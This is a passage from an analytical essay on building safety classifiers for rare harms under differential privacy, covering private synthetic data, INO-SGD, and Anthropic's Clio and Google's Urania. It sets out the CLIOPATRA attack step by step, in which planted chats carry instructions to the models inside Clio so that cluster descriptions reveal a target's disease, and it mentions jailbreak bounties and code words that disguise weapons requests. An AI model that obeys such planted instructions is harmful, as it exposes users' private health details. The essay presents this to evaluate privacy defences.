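Either way, the developer uses the privacy budget only once. Staff can then read the artificial messages, correct their labels, share them and train any number of classifiers on them, because the privacy guarantee also covers later uses of the output. This is a big advantage over training each classifier privately on the original messages, where every new attempt uses more of the budget.

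The drawback is that the generator can lose rare cases before a classifier trains on them. Suppose there are 5,000 candidates and the noise in each vote count has a standard deviation of five. If three private messages use a new code word and all vote for the same candidate, it gets three votes. About 1,400 candidates with no real votes would score higher than that through noise alone. If 500 messages spread their votes evenly over ten candidates, each gets 50, and the noise hardly matters. The public model also has to write something close to the rare messages, or their votes will go to candidates that lack the relevant content.

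Bao and colleagues designed their method to leave out rare texts. It converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar texts, and publishes a noisy average for each large group. A language model then turns the averages back into text. The researchers define a text as infrequent if fewer than a chosen number of texts lie within a chosen distance of it. They want to make it unlikely that a generator will produce something close to one person's unusual message, which they point out ordinary differential privacy doesn't prevent. This is a sensible extra protection for users, but it would remove the unusual examples that a safety classifier most needs.

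Even very weak privacy can remove specific information. *ContinuousBench* (2026) tests whether models can answer questions about a collection of documents after training on synthetic versions of it. Models learned much of the content from ordinary synthetic text but little from text written by privately trained generators, even at ε = 100. Rare items such as names and numbers tend to produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks. A classifier doesn't need to recall exact facts, so it might lose less, but recognizing a disguised weapons request may depend on one or two unusual words.

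The private text could still look fairly similar to the original by MAUVE, a common measure of the similarity between two collections of text. A safety team should therefore judge synthetic data by training a classifier on it and measuring the classifier's recall on real examples of the rare harm. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) found that the quality of the writing can also suffer.

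The choice of generator affects which classes the synthetic data preserves. *Apply Differential Privacy with caution or you could bias your synthetic data* (2022), a summary of research on tables and images by the synthetic-data company Hazy, compares three private generators. PrivBayes made large and small classes more equal in size, while PATE-GAN sometimes failed completely to learn parts of the data. Classifiers trained on the synthetic data generally lost more accuracy on small classes. But in some settings they did better than classifiers trained privately on the real data, much as Rosenblatt and colleagues found with tables.

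A developer can balance the classes by generating equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages. But if the generator has learned only plainly worded requests, it will just produce more of them.

### Augmentation against bias

Another way to balance the data is to edit existing examples. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a small text generator with 82 million parameters. It first measured how toxic the model's continuations were for prompts about men and women. After ordinary fine-tuning, the average score was 0.016 higher for prompts about women. After private fine-tuning, the gap was 0.052 at ε = 3 and 0.087 at ε = 20.

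Oddly, the gap was larger under weaker privacy, and the researchers found no smooth trend across privacy budgets. But private training increased gender bias on all six of their measures. Their explanation is similar to the one for rare digits: text that goes against a stereotype is less common, so its gradients are longer and clipping shrinks them more.

They then added a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped, so that "a man works as a doctor" also appeared as "a woman works as a doctor". Private training increased bias less when they treated more of the training text this way. The correlation was −0.97 for how often the model mentioned men or women, −0.71 for toxicity and only −0.28 for negative sentiment.

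As with oversampling, the twins weaken privacy, which the paper doesn't discuss. If the training algorithm counts a sentence and its twin as separate examples, a guarantee of ε = 3 for each could be as weak as ε = 6 for the original. Clipping each pair together would avoid this. Twins of synthetic sentences, such as the paired prompts in *HaloGuard 1.0*, don't have this problem.

Word swaps could help a safety classifier with threats or abuse that mostly target one group in the training data. They can't turn a plainly worded weapons request into a riddle, because that takes more than replacing a few words.

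### Weaker protection for the rare examples

A developer could also protect most people's data and give the few rare examples a larger privacy budget, or exempt them. This would probably work. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digit experiment, exempting the rare eights from clipping could have given them a signal about 35 times the noise early in training, matching a common digit's signal after clipping.

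But it shifts the risk to the people who would be harmed most by exposure, and whose messages may already leak more than typical ones. A larger privacy budget loosens the limit on what an attacker can learn about them, and an exemption removes that limit.

A developer can't withdraw privacy protection only from people who intend harm, even if a person who asks for help with a weapon has less claim to privacy than a person in crisis. When harmful requests are very rare, most flagged messages come from people like novelists and researchers, and any of them whom reviewers mislabel would lose their protection too.

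Selective differential privacy, which Srivastava and colleagues mention briefly, is a narrower exemption. It protects only the parts of the data marked as sensitive, such as names and addresses. That could suit a fraud classifier, but in a message about suicide, the sensitive fact is usually what the classifier has to learn.

Exempting examples that don't come from any user is much safer. A developer can train on harmful text written from a policy without clipping or noise, and use DP-SGD only for real messages. This gives the model a strong training signal for the rare category without weakening anyone's privacy guarantee.

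### When the most exposed people choose more privacy

The opposite arrangement lets each person choose their own privacy budget. The people who would be harmed most if their data were exposed will probably choose the strictest budgets, and the classifier may then work worse for others like them.

*INO-SGD* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem. An existing method gives people with stricter privacy budgets either a lower clipping limit or a smaller chance of entering each batch. Suppose 500 people who wrote about suicide choose a clipping limit a quarter as high as everyone else's. Their messages then influence the model no more than 125 messages with the ordinary limit would. A harm can therefore become rare in effect even when the data contain many examples of it.

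Early in training, the model can even get worse at recognising these messages. Suppose the harmless messages in a batch have a combined gradient four times as large as that of the suicidal ones, pointing 120 degrees away from it. Half of the harmless gradient then directly opposes the suicidal one, and that half is twice as large as the gradient it opposes. In ordinary training this phase tends to pass, because the larger group's gradients shrink as the model learns it. Fixed clipping limits can prolong the phase. In a test on ten classes of photographs, the privacy budget ran out before it ended.

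INO-SGD changes each training step:

1. Rank the examples in the batch by the model's current error on them.
2. Clip each gradient to its owner's limit.
3. Keep the gradients of high-error examples whole, and shrink those at the low-error end.
4. Add noise to the sum and update the model.

Dropping the examples with the lowest error would break the privacy guarantee, because adding one person's example could push out someone else's and so change the sum by more than the limit for one person. INO-SGD instead reduces the weights gradually over a tail of fixed length, and Tian and colleagues prove that this keeps each person's influence within the limit.

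On image benchmarks, accuracy rose by about 10% for people with stricter budgets, and overall accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. Recall fell moderately for some people with looser budgets. In a safety classifier, those people would mostly be people who wrote harmless messages, so even a small loss could add many false alarms. If the share of harmless messages that the classifier correctly passes fell from 99% to 98%, false alarms would double.

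Most of these experiments also gave each data owner a separate class of pictures. In reality, some people who write about suicide would accept a looser privacy budget, and the classifier could learn from their messages to recognise other people's, so the imbalance might be milder than in the tests. INO-SGD doesn't need to know which examples belong to a rare category, so it might also help with disguised requests. However, mislabelled messages also have high errors, so they would keep their full weight too.

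Individual budgets create another risk. If mainly people who wrote suicidal messages ask for extra privacy, a request suggests that the person wrote one. A service could reduce this risk by giving everyone a strict budget by default.

### Consent and expert-built data

Some people may agree to donate their conversations. If one in a thousand of the ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week later agreed, that week would supply about 1,300 examples. The request should come after the crisis, when the person is better able to decide.

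However, volunteers would not be typical. People who died cannot volunteer, and their conversations may be the most important for a classifier to recognise. Volunteers who agree to help train a classifier have also not agreed to public exposure, so their messages may still need differential privacy. The approach fails almost completely for weapons, as does asking users to label their own messages.

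Experts can fill part of that gap by writing the examples themselves. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across their questions. This is slow work. In later tests, testers made about 53,000 queries for each of the 13 serious weaknesses they found. But a developer can generate hundreds of variations on each successful attack and train on them without using any privacy budget.

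Clinicians could do the same for suicide by writing conversations that contain indirect warning signs. Their examples would reflect the signs they already recognise, so the developer would still need real conversations to find signs the clinicians had missed.

### With five, 500 or 50,000 private examples

No experiment has compared all these remedies on a severe harm, so this order of preference is a judgement based on the evidence. The numbers are counts of people who each contributed one example of the same kind of harm.

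Private training is unlikely to help with only five examples, because a strict privacy budget such as ε = 1 leaves them so little influence on the model. A better approach is for an authorised specialist to read them, describe the trick in general terms and generate training text from that description. The five originals can then serve as a small test set. Differential privacy doesn't cover the specialist's reading, so the description must not repeat anything that could identify one of the five people.

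With 500 real examples, the developer could start from a pretrained model, train it on text written from the policy, and then privately fine-tune a small part of it on half of the real examples. The other half would be enough to measure recall fairly precisely. If the private step doesn't raise recall at the service's false-positive rate, the developer should leave it out to avoid the privacy risk. Private synthetic text looks less promising here because the generator may lose the details that make the examples useful.

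With 50,000 examples, private fine-tuning of a pretrained model is the natural first choice. Private synthetic text is worth trying if several teams need the data or if staff need to read examples without seeing real messages. The developer should also check how many of the 50,000 examples involve each kind of harm. If only five are disguised requests, the advice for five examples still applies to those.

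## Finding new kinds of harm in conversations analysed privately

All of this advice assumes that someone has already noticed the harm and can recognise examples of it. Developers increasingly use tools that hide individual conversations to study how people use their models. These tools are good at showing patterns across thousands of people but usually miss something that only five people do.

### How Clio works

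Anthropic's tool, Clio, groups similar conversations so that staff can read descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Extract. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants done, leaving out private details.
2. Cluster. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar answers with a standard method called k-means.
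3. Drop small clusters. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Summarise. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Audit. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

Analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the extracted answers and none of the final descriptions. The tool was renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to the original announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024).

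### Checking safety classifiers

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio on 500,000 conversations to look for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers. A Claude model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. The researchers compared the average score in each cluster of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they differed showed where the classifiers might have made mistakes.

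The false alarms included requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of a cluster about writing uncensored novels with extreme sex and violence, and 31% of a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These percentages only approximate recall, because some conversations in each cluster may have been harmless.

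This comparison is a good way to find a common blind spot without listing the possible ones in advance. But it treats the Claude model's score as the truth. The score agreed well with human ratings on 200 conversations (a correlation of 0.84), but the comparison can't reveal harm that is disguised well enough to get past both the scoring model and the classifiers. Averaging also hides rare cases. If five conversations in a cluster of 500 score 5 and the rest score 1, the average is only 1.04.

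Clio found some misuse that no single conversation would have revealed. Many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the individual conversations broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation. Clio is well suited to finding harms like this one, which repeat the same pattern many times.

### What happens to five conversations

Suppose that five conversations in a million use the name of a board game as code for a dangerous chemical. If they form their own cluster, Clio drops it for being too small. More likely, they end up in a large cluster about board games. If that cluster has 500 conversations and the summarising model reads a random 50 of the extracted answers, it has about a 41% chance of reading an answer from any of the five. Even then, its description of the 50 answers would probably leave out such a rare case.

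Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company merges some clusters that are too small to release, so one description may cover unrelated activities.

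### The threshold in a private rule

Clio's minimum cluster size carries no mathematical guarantee. Gopi, Gulhane and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Set Union*, describe the standard way to publish a list of categories with differential privacy. In the simplest case, each user contributes one category:

1. Count the users in each category.
2. Add Laplace noise to each count, with a scale of 1/ε.
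3. Publish only the categories whose noisy count is above a threshold ρ.

The threshold has to protect someone who is alone in a category. Without that person, the category could not appear in the list at all, so the definition of differential privacy allows it to appear with a probability of at most δ when they take part. The chance that noise lifts a count of one above ρ is ½ × e^(−ε(ρ − 1)). Setting this equal to δ gives

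ρ = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

At ε = 1 and δ of one in a million, the threshold is about 14. A harm attempted by five people would then appear about once in 18,000 runs.

A better rule would hardly help. Harrison and Manurangsi (2026), in *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy*, extend an earlier proof of the best possible rule for users who contribute one category each. The best rule raises the chance of publication with each extra user by as much as the privacy definition permits, which is the group-privacy limit with a starting chance of zero. At the same ε and δ, the two rules give these chances:

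| Users in the category | Noise and threshold | Best possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.009% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 14 | 44% | 70% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Weaker privacy lowers the threshold. At ε = 8 it is below three users, so a harm attempted by five people would almost always appear, while at ε = 0.1 it is about 132. Changing δ has much less effect. At ε = 1, a tenfold increase in δ lowers the threshold by only 2.3 users.

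The threshold is an absolute number of users, not a share, so large services have an advantage, as they do in federated learning. If one user in ten million attempts a certain harm, a service with 900 million users has about 90 such people, enough for the category to appear if the analysis covers everyone. However, the software has to put all 90 in the same category. If each uses a different code word, it may count 90 categories with one user each.

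### Urania

Google researchers have built a version of Clio with a formal guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe these steps:

1. Summarise each conversation and convert the summary into numbers.
2. Find the centres of the clusters with a differentially private form of k-means, and assign each conversation to the nearest centre.
3. Add noise to each cluster's size and skip the clusters that then look too small.
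4. Have a language model choose up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations, from a fixed list of about 200.
5. Add noise to the keyword counts and keep the most common keywords in each cluster.
6. Have a language model write a description from those keywords alone.

The model that writes the descriptions never reads a conversation, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on a model's ability to remove names. However, the guarantee applies per conversation, not per user.

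The keyword list makes new harms hard to describe. A developer can build the list from public chats, which may not mention the harm, or from private ones with a threshold like the one above. If each conversation can propose five keywords, the threshold under Liu and colleagues' formula is 66 for the same ε and δ. A code word that five people use therefore wouldn't get onto the list, and no description could contain it. Descriptions can omit even ordinary subjects. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, Urania described the conversation as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

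Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured what share of the topics in a simplified Clio's descriptions also appeared in Urania's. The totals below add up the budgets for all the steps:

| Total ε | Topics that also appeared |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters Urania produced fell from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to 300 at ε = 5. Between ε = 17 and ε = 14, it lost 11% of its clusters but 36% of its topic coverage. The researchers suspect that private clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which.

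A language model preferred Urania's descriptions to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. But when it scored the descriptions separately, both tools averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so the preference is weak evidence of whether either would reveal an unusual harm.

Google researchers have also used Urania to study how people generate and edit images with Gemini (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*). They sorted 2.1 million conversations into roughly 800 clusters, such as Polaroid-style photos and restaurant menus, without looking at any images or prompts. Each conversation had a very strong privacy guarantee, with ε of at most 0.04 and δ of zero.

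The researchers were not looking for misuse, and their method would have been a poor way to find it. They dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, or about one in every 42,000 conversations. They also removed conversations that fitted none of their five categories. Among recreational images, they kept only clusters that matched trends they already knew about from the press, social media and blogs.

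Discovery is even harder when δ is zero, because the formula then has no finite threshold. However many people use a new word, a private tool can't publish it unless it might have produced the same word without their data.

Random sampling can make ε small, but it also leaves few examples of rare harms. If a tool satisfies ε = 1.6 for the conversations it analyses, and those are a random 1% of the total, ε for the full set is about 0.04. A harm that occurs in 500 conversations would appear in only about five of those analysed.

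### An attack on Clio

A developer might conclude that informal protection is the better choice, since Clio's minimum could be set as low as five. But a minimum cluster size doesn't protect people from someone who can fill the cluster. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, demonstrated this on a local copy of Clio. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease the person told the chatbot about:

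1. The attacker writes a chat that mentions the same age, gender and symptom, so that Clio is likely to put it in the same cluster as the target's chat.
2. The chat also contains instructions to the models inside Clio, telling them to keep its wording and to name the disease in the cluster's description.
3. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies. Clio publishes the cluster only if the target's chat joins them.
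4. The attacker searches the published descriptions for the known details and reads off the disease.

The researchers added 100 synthetic medical chats to 1,000 real chats from a public dataset, then tested the attack on the synthetic ones. Guessing from the known details alone was right 22% of the time. The attack was right 34% of the time when Clio ran on Claude models, and 39% when a language model helped to interpret the descriptions. When Clio ran on Qwen, a family of open models, those figures were 71% and 81%.

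A more cautious version answered only when a matching description named a disease. With the Claude models, it answered for 17% of the targets and was right every time.

The attack became much less effective on larger datasets. With five known symptoms and the Claude models, the cautious version succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, but only 2% among 100,000. Even so, 2% is a serious failure for a tool meant to protect everyone. Across the four model families tested, Clio's audit step flagged none of the 163 descriptions that revealed a disease, and gave more than half of them the best possible privacy rating.

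Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania. With the Claude models, the cautious attack's answers were right 48% of the time at ε = 25, compared with 100% against Clio, because noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description. The figure rose to 65% at ε = 50. Even these very loose guarantees made the attack less reliable, which is encouraging for formal privacy, but Urania would find fewer topics at a stricter setting.

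Anthropic considers it possible to plant conversations, but thinks the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's sampling window only afterwards, and planted chats would have to be picked by random sampling and then pass human review. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published clusters, without success. But they worked from finished descriptions, so their audit did not test planted chats.

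I think Anthropic is right that the attack would be hard to carry out today. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would have to submit about 49,000 copies to get 49 into the sample, and the target's chat would have only a one-in-1,000 chance of being sampled. But this protection comes from sampling rather than the minimum. Lowering the minimum to five to reveal rare harms would cut the copies needed to about 4,000.

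Anthropic instead plans to raise its minimums substantially. The Imperial College team had linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. A higher minimum makes such links less likely, but it will also hide more rare harms.

In its research on ChatGPT use, OpenAI instead sorts conversations into predefined categories and publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users, according to Annamalai and colleagues. Fixed categories make private details less likely to leak, but they can't reveal a harm that has no category.

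### Turning the protections off

For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster size or the audit step, and authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. This makes small clusters visible, but privacy then depends on who has access, and Marlinspike objects to this kind of monitoring. Removing these safeguards also doesn't help find five conversations that end up in a cluster about board games.

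Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes another source of leads. When outside researchers' studies turn up misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its safety team. Those studies still use minimum cluster sizes, so they are more likely to reveal a common problem than a new and rare one.

### Targeted searches

A search can narrow the data before clustering. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about politics and voting, then ran Clio on them. The company did something similar after launching a model that could operate a computer.

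Suppose 50 conversations in a million involve a new harm, and a rough filter catches 80% of them along with 1% of the rest. The filtered set then has 40 harmful conversations among about 10,000. Their share rises from one in 20,000 to one in 250, which makes them much more likely to form their own cluster.

Filtering doesn't increase the number of harmful conversations, though. If there are only five, a private rule at ε = 1 would still hide them. The filter also has to be broad enough to catch a kind of harm nobody has described yet. For example, a search for dangerous chemicals could easily miss the board-game code.

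Filtering can also reduce false leads. Anthropic warns in its appendix that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing is wrong. Anthropic recommends letting Claude answer "nothing notable", or clustering only conversations that a separate classifier has flagged.

### Reports, red-teaming and human review

User reports can reveal a harm after a single case. Someone who got dangerous advice, or a parent who found a disturbing conversation on a child's phone, can explain what was wrong. What people choose to disclose about themselves needs no privacy threshold, although their reports may also contain other people's private details. Like volunteered conversations, reports are of little use for detecting weapons requests.

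Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to misuse a model, can find new kinds of harm without using anyone's private conversations. It is limited to what testers think to try, but they don't need to guess a real attacker's exact wording. If a tester discovers that the model accepts game names as codes for chemicals, the developer can search real conversations for the same trick.

Someone then has to read the results. At Anthropic, a few designated staff can review flagged conversations in a secure environment, and the company doesn't automatically ban accounts based on a Clio cluster alone. Reviewers need a lead, because reading at random would almost never turn up five conversations in a million. With a good lead, a reviewer might need to read only a few dozen conversations before adding the trick to the classifier's policy.
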